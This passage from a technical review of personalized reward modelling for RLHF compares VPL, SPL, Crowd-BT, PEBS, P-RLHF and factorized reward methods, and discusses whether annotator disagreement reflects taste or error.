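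Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that VPL also collapsed with weights far below this, between 0.0000003 and 0.00003. With four UltraFeedback users, it collapsed at every weight they tried. A penalty that small can hardly outweigh any real gain in prediction, so the cause probably lies in how the model trains. Kim and Kim suggest that noisy choices about complex texts make z unstable early in training. The reward model can fit much of the data from the prompt and response alone, so it learns to ignore z, and the encoder's output then drifts to the prior.

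To diagnose collapse, they create an opposite for each user by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair. A collapsed encoder returns the same distribution for the user and the opposite, while in a healthy one the mean of z changes sign and the variance stays the same. They also measure the share of active units, which are the numbers in z whose mean varies noticeably between users, and a share of zero indicates collapse.

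Their repair, swap-guided preference learning (SPL), has three parts. It first adds a term to the training loss that pushes the encoder towards the healthy pattern:

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and log variance for the user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the opposite, and cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The term is zero when the means are opposed and the variances match, and η sets the balance between these two conditions. The second part transforms the encoder's Gaussian distribution into a more flexible one. It separates information that reverses when the choices are swapped, which shifts z, from information that stays the same, which scales z. In the third part, z rescales and shifts the response's embedding instead of being appended to it, so that an uncertain z has less influence on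 the score.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Kim and Kim obtained these accuracies:

| Dataset | Pooled model | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.7% | 75.3% | 100% |
| UltraFeedback, two users | 62.6% | 62.7% | 63.7% |
| UltraFeedback, four users | 57.4% | 57.1% | 62.2% |

With four users, none of VPL's units were active, compared with 96% of SPL's. With two users, 91% of VPL's units were active, yet it predicted choices no better than the pooled model. So z can differ between users without improving predictions. The two-user figures also differ greatly from those of Poddar and colleagues. A pooled model cannot reach 62% if both users judge every test pair and always disagree, so Kim and Kim's version of the data must contain pairs on which the users agree, or more choices from one user than from the other.

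Most of the improvement comes from the second part, the flexible distribution. With four users, the extra loss term alone left accuracy at 57.2% with no active units, the flexible distribution alone reached 59.1%, and the flexible distribution with either of the other parts reached 62.1%. The third part mattered more when Kim and Kim reversed a quarter of the labels. In that test, on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the full model still had 61.4% accuracy, against 58.1% without the third part. When they gave the model only two to four pairs per user, SPL's advantage over the pooled model shrank to about one point, which is a concern for a method meant for people who have made few choices. SPL's users are also still simulated from GPT-4's scores, so the repair doesn't show that VPL would work on real people.

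### Real people's choices

Others have tested VPL on real people's comparisons. *SynthesizeMe!* used PRISM and Chatbot Arena, keeping only people with at least five comparisons, questions that seemed open to personalization, and pairs on which several language models disagreed. Lee and colleagues used PRISM and a dataset of people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, with 100 or 150 comparisons per person. All figures are shares of choices predicted correctly.

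| Data | Re-run by | Pooled model | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, 3B model | *SynthesizeMe!* | 61.7% | 58.3% |
| PRISM, 8B model | *SynthesizeMe!* | 64.3% | 58.2% |
| Chatbot Arena, 3B model | *SynthesizeMe!* | 69.0% | 56.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, 8B model | *SynthesizeMe!* | 68.3% | 54.9% |
| PRISM | Lee and colleagues | 60.1% | 59.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 per person | Lee and colleagues | 59.5% | 58.1% |
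| Reddit summaries, 150 per person | Lee and colleagues | 60.9% | 57.7% |

VPL did worse than the pooled model every time. The first four rows exaggerate the gap, because the pooled model learned from the unfiltered data, including people with too few comparisons for VPL to use. Lee and colleagues' comparison is closer, and on PRISM the 0.9-point difference is about as large as the variation between their repeated runs. They attribute VPL's weakness to inferring each person in isolation, which they say leads to collapse when feedback is sparse, as it is in PRISM. But collapse alone would bring VPL down to the pooled model's accuracy, not below it. Perhaps a useless z also adds noise to the scores, or the re-runs used settings that didn't suit VPL.

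Dong and colleagues compared VPL with seven other methods on the Reddit summaries, using the five annotators who had made the most choices. All the methods performed about equally well except one that retrieved past examples. Each annotator agreed with the majority on 81% to 87% of pairs, so there were few differences between them for a hidden variable to capture.

The most favourable re-run, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), used a different measure. Responses personalized with VPL won 78% to 80% of comparisons with responses from the initial language model. This shows that VPL's scores can improve on the initial model's responses, but a pooled reward model also tends to do that, so the result doesn't show that z helped.

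### What the hidden variable stands for

Poddar and colleagues write that z might represent an annotator's "lived experience" or the style of response the person would like. The objective doesn't require z to represent either. Its likelihood term depends on the texts and the choices, so it has the same value whatever caused those choices.

Four new users might each pick the longer explanation of vaccines nine times out of ten. One enjoys detail. Another doesn't read the answers and clicks the longer one because it looks thorough. A third has misread the instructions and thinks she is marking the answer that needs cutting. The fourth wrongly believes that any short answer about vaccines must be hiding something. If their choices are the same, the encoder gives all four the same distribution over z, and the reward model gives them the same scores. More choices narrow the estimate for each user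 equally, because the variance measures uncertainty about a user's type, not about the reasons for their choices.

Some habits would not end up in z. VPL receives the two texts but not their positions on the screen, so someone who always clicks the left-hand answer appears to choose at random. z can encode a habit as a preference only if the habit follows something in the texts, such as length or formatting. *SynthesizeMe!* uses the term preference attribution for the general difficulty that, without further feedback, it is hard to know whether a response's content or its presentation decided the choice. Its method proposes written reasons for a person's choices and keeps those that help to predict the same person's other choices, so it can keep a wrong reason that predicts well.

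The misreading also shows a limit of the descriptive reading. A high score for the longer text correctly predicts what this user will click, but she would rather have the shorter one. To infer her preferences from her choices, a developer has to assume that she understood the task. Kim and Kim's invented opposite makes the same choices as a user who misunderstood every question and always marked the worse answer. SPL learns to place a user and her opposite at mirrored positions in z, but its loss does not identify which of them is confused.

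The model can also attribute some annotators' false beliefs to a new user. Suppose the six annotators who like short explanations are the same six who choose Zuma as South Africa's president. After a new user picks two short explanations, the model gives him a 99% chance of belonging to their type and an 89% chance of choosing Zuma, although nobody has asked him about South Africa. With more annotators, an accidental link like this would fade, but a real one would remain, for instance if people who had learned the same outdated fact at school also shared a taste in explanations.

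The UltraFeedback experiment already contains a version of this. One of its four users ranks responses by GPT-4's truthfulness score, and the other three ignore that score. Whenever the more helpful response is less truthful, a perfect VPL model has to score it higher for the user who cares about helpfulness. The experiment counts that as a correct prediction and treats indifference to truth like any other preference.

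Poddar and colleagues assume that some differences between people reflect equally valid moral or cultural perspectives, but warn that a personalized model could become sycophantic or adapt to users with bad intentions. They suggest that a designer could list topics on which the system should not personalize, and that disagreement across values of z could help find responses that divide people. In the running example, this second method would flag the vaccine pair and the Zuma pair equally.

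The same z could help a developer discount the votes of people who often pick false answers, but the VPL objective trains the reward model to predict their next false choice from z and score that answer higher.

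## One quality, unequal judges

A developer who wants to discount the votes of people who often pick false answers has to know who cast each vote, as does a developer of a personalized chatbot. But here each response has a single score, r(x,y), and each annotator gets a number for how closely their choices follow it. The model doesn't use the annotators' numbers when it scores a response for a new user, so the response gets the same score for everyone.

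This version of the quality reading leads one to expect disagreement, so the spread of ratings in PRISM doesn't refute it.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

Dawid and Skene published an early method of this kind in 1979, in *Maximum likelihood estimation of observer error-rates using the EM algorithm*. It applies when several observers sort the same objects into categories and nobody knows the true categories. The method starts with a guess, such as the most common answer for each object. From that guess it estimates how often each observer makes mistakes, then uses those error rates to weigh the observers' reports and improve the guess. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

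Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted this approach to comparisons. Their model, Crowd-BT, extends the Bradley–Terry model to crowds of online workers:

P(k picks A over B) = η_k σ(Δ) + (1 − η_k) σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the common score gap, A minus B, and η_k is judge k's reliability, the chance that their choice agrees with the true order. For a judge with η = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A judge with η = 0.5 picks A half the time whatever the gap, so their votes have no effect on the scores. A judge with η = 0 tends to pick the worse response, and Crowd-BT counts each of their votes for the other side. Chen and colleagues describe such judges as malicious or poorly informed, and mention people who misunderstand the labelling criteria.

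One test of Crowd-BT used passages from 491 documents with established reading levels from 1 to 12. Online workers compared passages and said which was harder to read. With 12,728 comparisons from 624 workers, Crowd-BT put 69.8% of document pairs in the right order, 1.6 percentage points more than the Bradley–Terry model and 2.9 points more than taking a majority vote on each pair first. The gain is small, probably because most of the workers were good at the task. Crowd-BT estimated that about half of them were perfectly reliable.

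### Choosing whom to ask

In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) also assume that judges share one reward function, and study which judge a system should consult when consulting has a cost. Each judge, or "teacher", has a rationality, written here as ρ, and picks A over B with probability σ(ρΔ). A teacher with ρ = 0 picks at random, and one with a very high ρ almost always picks the better option.

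In their main example, a recommender system has to learn which kinds of research paper are most relevant to a PhD student, and it can ask professors of varying accuracy. The score measures relevance to one student, so it can differ between students as long as it doesn't depend on which professor is judging. A reward model could therefore depend on the user it serves and still treat annotators as better or worse judges of what is good for that user.

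The most accurate teacher isn't always the most useful. Suppose application papers are better for the student than benchmark papers, and the system needs to know by how much. A professor with ρ = 50 picks the application paper almost every time, whether the gap is 1 or 3. One with ρ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 and 82% if it is 3, so the system can estimate the gap from how often this professor errs. In simulations on 20 such problems, a system that chose whom to ask learned the papers' relevance much more accurately than one that asked a random teacher.

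Freedman and colleagues also apply their framework to vaccine trials, where the "teachers" are COVID-19 tests that differ in accuracy and price. The single-quality assumption clearly holds there, because a patient either has the infection or doesn't, but it is less obviously true of the annotators who motivate the work. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time in three well-known RLHF projects, and they treat such differences as matters of expertise or context. They leave differences in values to social choice theory, the study of how to combine different people's preferences. A developer with conflicting votes still has to decide whether they reflect expertise or context, or a difference in values.

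### Per-person corrections on PRISM

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for differences between the participants in PRISM. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. Raj first trains a pooled reward model on the participants' choices and then fits a line for each participant that converts the model's score into that person's rating:

rating = a × score + b

The slope a is how many points the person's rating rises when the score rises by 1. The offset b is the rating they give a response with a score of 0. The pooled reward model stays the same.

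Someone with only a few ratings will have an unreliable line, so PEBS moves each person's slope and offset towards the average:

corrected value = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × average, where ω = τ²/(τ² + V)

Here τ² measures how much people truly differ, and V measures how uncertain the estimate for this person is. V falls as the person rates more responses, so ω rises towards 1. In Raj's figures for PRISM, τ² for the offset is about 116 and V is roughly 552 divided by the number of ratings, so ω is 0.56 after six ratings and 0.93 after 60. If a participant's own ratings suggest that she scores responses 20 points above average, PEBS raises its predictions for her by about 11 points after six ratings and by 18.5 after 60.

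Raj tested this on 1,394 participants by predicting ratings left out of the fitting. One line for everyone had a typical error of 25.5 points out of 100. Separate lines cut this to 23.7 and the shrunken lines to 23.3, which is 8.6% better than the single line. The improvement fell to 5.9% when Raj left whole conversations out of the fitting. About 28% of participants got worse predictions than from the single line. Raj notes that if the people with few ratings come mainly from underrepresented groups, shrinkage pulls those groups towards the average.

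Most of the improvement comes from the offsets, which alone achieve 7.5%. Some of it remains even when Raj shuffles the reward model's scores, so that part must come from learning that some people give higher marks. Early RLHF researchers had the same problem. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers first asked for ratings from 1 to 10 and found that two good labellers often ranked responses similarly but used the numbers differently.

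PEBS doesn't improve predictions of which response a person will choose. Accuracy is 68.3% with or without the corrections, because a linear correction with a positive slope keeps responses in the same order. Only one of the 1,394 corrected slopes was negative, and a negative slope is the closest equivalent here to a judge with η = 0. This suggests that few people in PRISM consistently rate responses in the opposite order to the pooled model, although shrinkage makes negative slopes rarer and opposite preferences on different topics could cancel out.

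Raj presents the corrections as a new form of pluralism rather than as errors. This pluralism concerns how people use a rating scale, and the paper separates it from reasonable disagreement about content. This is close to the idea of one quality reported in different ways, but the paper also attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in values, because the slopes differ far more than rating noise would explain. That shows the differences are stable but not that they are about values, since someone who always stays near the middle of the scale also has a stable slope. Raj also found that six demographic features explained almost none of the variation.

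### The same choices from error and from taste

In the running example, the descriptive reading gives a personal gap of +2.20 to the six annotators who like the short vaccine explanation, A, and −2.20 to the four who don't. Crowd-BT can explain the same choices with one gap. Let Δ = 2.20 for everyone, with η = 1 for the six and η = 0 for the four. The formula then gives

- for each of the six, 1 × σ(2.20) + 0 × σ(−2.20) = 90%
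- for each of the four, 0 × σ(2.20) + 1 × σ(−2.20) = 10%.

On this account the short explanation is better and the four are bad judges. But one can equally well suppose that the long explanation is better and the six are bad judges. Changing Δ to −Δ and every η to 1 − η turns the formula into

(1 − η_k) σ(−Δ) + η_k σ(Δ),

which is the original with its two terms in a different order. Every predicted choice stays the same, for any number of judges and pairs, as long as one reverses all the gaps and all the reliabilities together.

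| Explanation | Gap, A minus B | η of the six | η of the four | Six pick A | Four pick A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | +2.20 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| B is better | −2.20 | 0 | 1 | 90% | 10% |
| A is much better | +2.83 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 90% | 10% |
| Two tastes | +2.20 for the six, −2.20 for the four | none | none | 90% | 10% |

Choices on a single pair don't fix the size of the common gap either, since a larger gap with less reliable judges fits just as well, as in the row with a gap of 2.83. All four explanations have the same average loss of 0.33, so more votes on this pair can't distinguish between them. The table also applies unchanged if A is Zuma and B is Ramaphosa. In that case, the row in which B is better is correct, and the six are the poor judges.

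### What breaks the tie

Annotators usually judge many pairs, and Crowd-BT gives each of them only one reliability. If ten annotators each judge the same 100 pairs, it has 100 gaps and ten reliabilities to adjust, while a model of separate tastes has 1,000 personal gaps. Crowd-BT can therefore fail to fit the data. Suppose all ten annotators pick a clear explanation over a garbled one 90% of the time. If the four who like long explanations had η = 0, they would pick the garbled one 90% of the time. Their agreement with the six is good evidence that they can recognise a bad explanation and happen to like detail. A score with a shared part and a personal part, as in the model by Li and colleagues, fits this pattern better.

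But a good fit doesn't prove that the minority are making mistakes. If every pair in the data offered a short and a long answer, the four would oppose the six every time, and one reliability per judge would fit perfectly even though the judges differed only in taste. A bad fit doesn't prove that tastes differ either, because people can be reliable on some subjects and not on others. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) gives each teacher a separate rationality for each category of question, which seems sensible when one annotator knows medicine and another knows history. But if a developer did the same with η and kept narrowing the categories, each judge would eventually have a separate reliability for every pair, and the model could again reproduce any set of tastes.

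Even when one reliability per judge fits well, something has to determine whether higher scores mean better or worse. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with η = 1 for everyone, on the assumption that most judges are reliable. If that is doubtful, they suggest first checking each judge on a few "gold" pairs, whose correct order experts know. In a simulation, they gave 100 objects true scores and had 100 judges label 400 pairs, with ten labels per pair. The table shows the share of all possible pairs that each method ordered correctly.

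| Judges' average reliability | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at η = 1 | Crowd-BT, with five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 88.2% | 89.9% | 89.9% |
| 0.67 | 80.0% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| 0.50 | 54.2% | 84.9% | 85.0% |
| 0.33 | 17.1% | 10.9% | 89.7% |
| 0.17 | 14.4% | 12.2% | 87.8% |

When the average reliability was 0.33, Crowd-BT without gold pairs did worse than the simple model. It ranked only 10.9% of pairs correctly, but reversing its ranking would get about 89% right, so it had recovered most of the order but in reverse. This probably happened because Crowd-BT started at η = 1, which gives the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking, and then refined that ranking in whichever direction it already leaned. Five pairs with known answers were enough to correct the direction.

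The assumption that most judges are reliable fails on the South African question, where six of the ten choose Zuma. Freedman and colleagues' model makes a similar assumption, because ρ cannot be negative and so no teacher can be wrong more often than right. Its best fit to the ten annotators takes the six as correct and sets ρ = 0 for the four who know the president's name, which treats them as guessing. Its average loss is 0.47, between 0.68 for the pooled model and 0.33 for the model with two tastes. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) takes each teacher's rationality as known in advance, which avoids the problem only if someone has already tested the teachers against some standard.

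Known answers are a better guide, but only for the questions they resemble. If the developer uses the South African question as a gold pair, the six annotators start with a reliability of about 0.1 and the four with 0.9. If the same six prefer a short explanation of vaccines, Crowd-BT will rank the long one higher because the people who know who the president is prefer it. That ranking relies on the assumption that knowing about South African politics and judging explanations are the same skill. Gold pairs can show whom to trust on checkable questions, but not whether there is a better length for an explanation.

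### When behaviour is the only evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always act the same way. Even someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could not rule out any reward function from that knowledge alone.

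When theories fit equally well, scientists usually choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and argue that it doesn't help to identify what a person wants from their behaviour. Among the simplest accounts of any behaviour are that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, that they want exactly what they do, and that they want the opposite and always fail. For any sensible account (p, R), where p is the planner and R the reward, the account (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour and takes about as long to write down. The six annotators might want a true answer and be out of date about South Africa, or they might want a false answer and always pick whatever they think serves them worst. The reversed solution in Crowd-BT has the same structure, with the scores as the reward and the reliabilities as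 the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complicated than the silly ones, and this is the easiest step to challenge. They argue that a full account of someone's biases needs an enormous amount of detail, such as how far the last digits of a social security number sway what a person will pay for chocolate, and how far for wine. But a person's behaviour is just as complicated. The shortest program that produces it might work by representing the person's aims and reasoning, since these are what produced the behaviour. The silly accounts, which are built from the behaviour, would then be slightly longer than the sensible one.

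One can also object that the argument proves too much. The history of the universe could be divided in equally silly ways, such as into an empty starting state and a "law" that lists every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity to find the real laws.

These replies have some force against the person who wants nothing. They are weaker against (−p, −R), which adds only two minus signs, and they don't help with Crowd-BT, because its two solutions have the same number of parameters and neither is more complicated than the other.

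Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation alone, about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. This helps developers somewhat, because they can use the same assumptions. Hardly anyone would deny that a person who asks who the South African president is wants the name of the current one. A developer could also show the six annotators a news report and see whether they change their answer. Treating the change as a correction rather than a new preference for Ramaphosa is still an assumption, but an easy one to accept. It is much harder to find a shared assumption about how long an explanation of vaccines should be.

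Someone who only wants to predict choices also avoids the problem, because every explanation in the table above predicts the same choices. A developer who trains a chatbot on the scores does face it. The chatbot will tell the six about Zuma if the developer treats their votes as a taste, and about Ramaphosa if the developer treats them as mistakes.

### Labellers working to instructions

In some datasets, the developers decided what counted as a good answer before collecting any votes. Dong et al. and Lee et al. tested personalized reward models on choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang et al. (2020) collected these data at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using posts that had a "TL;DR". The OpenAI researchers defined the task as producing summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments", and hired labellers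 because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves. They judged a summary by how faithfully it conveyed the post to someone who would read only the summary.

Stiennon and colleagues used prescriptive annotation. They gave the labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how well they were doing. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the comparisons checked, while the researchers agreed with one another on 73%.

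They took this trouble because labellers in the 2019 project had learned a different standard. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, labellers agreed with one another on the best summary 46% of the time but with the authors only 38% of the time, compared with 61% among the authors themselves and 25% for random picks. According to Stiennon and colleagues, those labellers preferred summaries that copied text from the post. If the 2019 team had fitted Crowd-BT to everyone's votes and assumed that most judges were reliable, the model might well have rated copying as good and the authors as poor judges.

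Suppose a labeller in the 2020 data keeps choosing summaries that repeat a post's opening sentence over ones that convey the whole post. Her ID will help a model predict her choices, but only by capturing a departure from her instructions. Crowd-BT would give her a lower reliability, whereas a user-conditioned reward model would give opening sentences a higher score whenever it received her ID. That higher score serves nobody, since she was paid to judge the summaries for other readers. Conditioning on labellers also had little disagreement to learn from here, because the five whom Dong and colleagues studied mostly agreed with the majority, as one would expect of people trained to one standard. The weak results of personalized models on these summaries are therefore poor evidence about how such models would do with people who had no instructions.

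The instructions leave some choices open. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that judging quality involves an "arbitrary decision" about how to trade length against coverage. Longer summaries explain about a third of the advantage that their largest model trained on feedback had over the same model without it. A related OpenAI project, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), listed coverage among its main criteria and penalized both including unnecessary small details and omitting important ones, but someone still has to decide which details are important. Two labellers who follow such instructions carefully can still differ consistently over length, as the ten annotators did with their vaccine explanations, and a model given their IDs would learn that difference along with any mistakes.

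The standard is also less certain than a known reading level or a president's name. A labeller with a reliability of 1 on the Reddit summaries would always agree with OpenAI's researchers, but the researchers disagreed with each other on about a quarter of the comparisons. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) questions whether researchers who disagree this often make a good baseline, and suggests looking for a subgroup of labellers whose judgments are closest to the researchers'.

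## A shared part and a personal part

The ten annotators in the running example split over length but agree in rejecting a garbled explanation. A middle position allows for both by writing the score as a sum:

r(x,y,u) = q(x,y) + d_u(x,y)

Here q is the part of the score common to everyone, and d_u is how far person u departs from it. The clear explanation scores higher than the garbled one because of q, while length affects the score through d_u. Whether q can be called quality, and d_u taste, depends on how training separates the two.

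### A generic user and a personal offset

Li and colleagues' personalized RLHF (P-RLHF) represents each person by an embedding e_u, a list of learned numbers. In one version, e_u = e_0 + o_u, where e_0 is the same for everyone and o_u is a personal offset. The generic user, u0, stands for anyone about whom nothing is known, and their embedding is just e_0.

The other version has no offsets. Each embedding is a weighted mix of K shared vectors:

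e_u = w_u1 v_1 + … + w_uK v_K

With ten shared vectors, the model needs only ten weights for each person instead of a full embedding. Li and colleagues took this idea from research on crowdsourced labelling, which sorts workers into clusters that make the same kinds of errors. They kept the mathematics but used the clusters to represent shared preferences instead of shared errors.

A reward model can use the embedding in two ways. It can read e_u in front of the prompt, as if it were a few extra words. Or it can multiply e_u, entry by entry, with the list of numbers h(x,y) that the network computes from the prompt and response, and add up the results. With offsets, the second way gives exactly the sum above:

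r(x,y,u) = (e_0 + o_u) · h(x,y) = e_0 · h(x,y) + o_u · h(x,y)

The first term is q and the second is d_u. When person u chooses A over B, the loss is

−α log σ(r(x,A,u) − r(x,B,u)) − (1 − α) log σ(r(x,A,u0) − r(x,B,u0))

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss for that person. The second term counts the same choice again as if the generic user had made it, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

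α looks like a setting for how personal the scores should be, but in principle it isn't one. If the network can give any person any score, each half reaches its own minimum for every α between 0 and 1. The ten annotators keep their personal gaps, and the generic user, who receives everyone's choices, gets the pooled gap of +0.32. In practice, both halves train the same network, so α does affect the result.

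### What P-RLHF learned

Li and colleagues ran their experiments with a version that needs no separate reward model, which used direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on the choices, and a response's implied score is proportional to how much training has raised the log of its probability.

The first experiment used the ten labellers with the most comparisons of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices with simulated ones. Seven always picked the longer summary and three always picked the shorter. The table shows how often the implied scores ranked the two summaries as the labeller would.

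| Model | Seven who pick long | Three who pick short | People not in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| Offsets | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |
| Five shared vectors | 89.2% | 94.8% | 54.6% |
| Two shared vectors | 82.3% | 51.2% | 55.0% |

Training didn't reliably find the two vectors that should be enough to represent two tastes, and the three labellers' results varied widely. Removing e_0 lowered accuracy on the ten labellers from 91.0% to 88.9%. Setting α = 1, which drops the generic user from the loss, raised accuracy to 93.5% but made predictions for new people fluctuate widely during training.

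For the three who always picked the shorter summary, the trained model wrote nothing. Li and colleagues had predicted this and call it the ideal behaviour. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who never picks the longer summary has an infinite score gap in favour of the shorter one, so an empty summary scores highest. This follows from the simulated choices, but a real reader who prefers shorter summaries does not want a blank page. The shared part could have prevented this if it had learned that a summary needs content, but it could not learn that because none of the summaries in the training data were empty. Everyone would agree that a blank summary is useless, but that agreement enters q only if some pair in the data tests it.

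In the second experiment, GPT-4 played six users, each with one strong preference, such as for answers a young child could understand or for unfriendly answers. The model learned these preferences from the users' choices alone. GPT-4 preferred the model's responses to those of a pooled model 91% of the time, and to those of the initial model with the user's preference stated in its prompt 70% of the time.

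The third experiment used PRISM. Both the personalized and the pooled model were given participants' profiles, so any advantage came from the embeddings. GPT-4o, acting as the participant, favoured the personalized responses in 62% to 66% of 76 comparisons from 20 people. Li and colleagues count a tie as a win for both sides, so any ties would put two equally good models above 50%. Without the profile text, a model with ten shared vectors scored 51% on the same comparisons, but 65% on a larger set of 256 from 70 people.

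One of Li and colleagues' examples shows how hard it can be to decide what belongs in each part. A participant who wanted a chatbot to be a friend and a good listener wrote that drinking alcohol is not a sin, and chose a reply that mentioned the health problems and accidents that heavy drinking can cause. Li and colleagues find this reply preachy, and think the personalized model did better by asking the participant to say more, without mentioning health. The participant might have liked that reply, but it leaves out the one piece of information that most people would probably want any reply to include, and that this participant's own choice favoured.

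### Scores as weighted sums

Another family of models gives up the explicit shared term. Reward factorization writes

r(x,y,u) = w_u · φ(x,y)

where φ(x,y) is a short list of scores from base functions that everyone shares, and w_u lists how much each of these scores counts for person u. If one base function measured brevity, the six might give it a positive weight and the four a negative one. A preference is shared when everybody's weights lead to the same choice.

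PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learns the base functions from data in which many people judged the same pairs. It starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each pair, where 1 means the person chose the first response and 0 the second. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table by the product of two much thinner ones, gives initial values for people's weights and the base scores. Training then adjusts both with the Bradley–Terry loss, plus a penalty on large weights. Without the initial values, results varied much more between runs.

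PRISM lacks the necessary overlap, so the researchers had language models play its participants and produce 50 judgments per prompt. They also created 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as preferring concise answers, drawn from seven opposed pairs.

Once the base functions are fixed, a new user's weights are the only unknowns. Finding them is ordinary logistic regression, which doesn't have the many false solutions that make the first stage unstable. After each answer, PReF finds the direction in which the user's weights are least certain and generates two responses that differ in that direction for the user to compare next. 15 answers collected this way were as informative as more than 40 answers to random questions. On the PRISM data, using more than six base functions brought little improvement.

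With the 84 simulated users, responses tailored after ten answers beat the initial model's 83% of the time, rising to 85% after 20 answers, while VPL stayed at 80%. On the PRISM data, responses tailored after ten answers won 80% of the time. Prompting the language model with the instructions that participants had written for themselves gave a win rate of only 62%.

The researchers also tested PReF on 28 volunteers, using base functions learned from the simulated users. Each volunteer compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, one answer was GPT-4o's default and the other was a version of it tailored to the volunteer. The volunteers preferred the tailored version 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

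This is encouraging for a method that had no prior data on real people's choices. But the test didn't include a default answer changed in the same way for everyone. If most volunteers preferred shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, shortening every answer would also have won most comparisons. The 67% therefore combines the effects of the volunteers' shared preferences and their individual ones.

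### Less certainty about new people

LoRe, by Bose and colleagues (2025), and the "reward features" of Barreto and colleagues (2025) also score responses by a weighted sum of shared functions. The variational version by Lee and colleagues represents each person by a distribution, as VPL does, and gives each base function a distribution in the same space. Base functions closer to the person get more weight, and the weights are positive and sum to 1. The model can then use patterns from the whole population to estimate the preferences of someone who has made few choices.

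Their loss also takes into account how much the base functions disagree. If μ is the weighted average of the base functions' score gaps and s² is their weighted variance, the chance that the person picks A is

σ(μ / √(1 + πs²/8))

Suppose one base function has a gap of +2.20 for the short explanation of vaccines and another has −2.20. A new user the model knows nothing about gets weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The average gap is 0.44, which the plain formula turns into a 61% chance of picking the short explanation. The corrected formula gives 57%, closer to the true pooled figure of 58%. When the base functions agree, s² is zero and the correction has no effect.

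On PRISM, this method predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, compared with 60.1% for a pooled model and 60.0% for LoRe. It improved calibration more than accuracy, reducing the average difference between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.084 for the pooled model to 0.027.

Lee and colleagues' results on simulated users suggest that people with supposedly very different tastes can share many preferences. Each simulated user ranks eight responses to a prompt by a personal mix of ten reward models, and the data pair her highest-ranked response with her lowest. In the most diverse setting, the pooled model still predicted 90.4% of choices. PReF reached 94.4% for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new ones, well below the pooled model. The ten reward models probably agree on most of the worst responses, so these pairs mainly reveal what everybody dislikes. Pairs of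 two good responses would leave more for d_u to explain.

### The data do not fix the split

A model that separates q from d_u appears to have discovered what people have in common. But the choices determine only the sum. Take any function s(x,y) and let

q′ = q − s and d′_u = d_u + s for every person u.

Then q′ + d′_u = q + d_u, so every score is the same as before, and so is every predicted choice. Any amount can move from the shared part to the personal parts, or back, without changing the loss. In the running example, all of these splits fit the ten annotators' choices equally well:

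| Gap in q, A minus B | d_u of each of the six | d_u of each of the four | What the split suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.20 | −2.20 | There are two tastes and nothing in common |
| +0.44 | +1.76 | −2.64 | The ten lean slightly towards A |
| +2.20 | 0 | −4.40 | A is better and the four depart from this |
| −2.20 | +4.40 | 0 | B is better and the six depart from this |

Choosing between the rows requires another rule. A natural one is that the personal parts must average zero, which makes q the average of everyone's scores, here 0.44 (the second row). Penalizing the sum of the squares of the personal parts has the same effect. Penalizing the sum of their absolute values instead makes q the median score, +2.20. This is the majority's score, so only the other four people have nonzero personal parts.

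The generic user in P-RLHF provides a third rule for separating the shared part from the personal part. When the embedding multiplies h(x,y), subtracting any vector from e_0 and adding it to every offset leaves all known people's scores unchanged. Only the generic half of the loss depends on e_0 alone, so that half determines the split. Because that half is a pooled loss, it sets the gap in q to +0.32.

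All three rules are reasonable and give a positive gap. If A is Zuma and B is Ramaphosa, the shared part favours Zuma by 0.32, 0.44 or 2.20, depending on the rule. If four of the annotators believed that Zuma was president and six knew that it was Ramaphosa, the sign would reverse, although the president would be the same. The common vector captures what people share on factuality, as Li and colleagues suggest, but it matches the facts only where most of the annotators are right.

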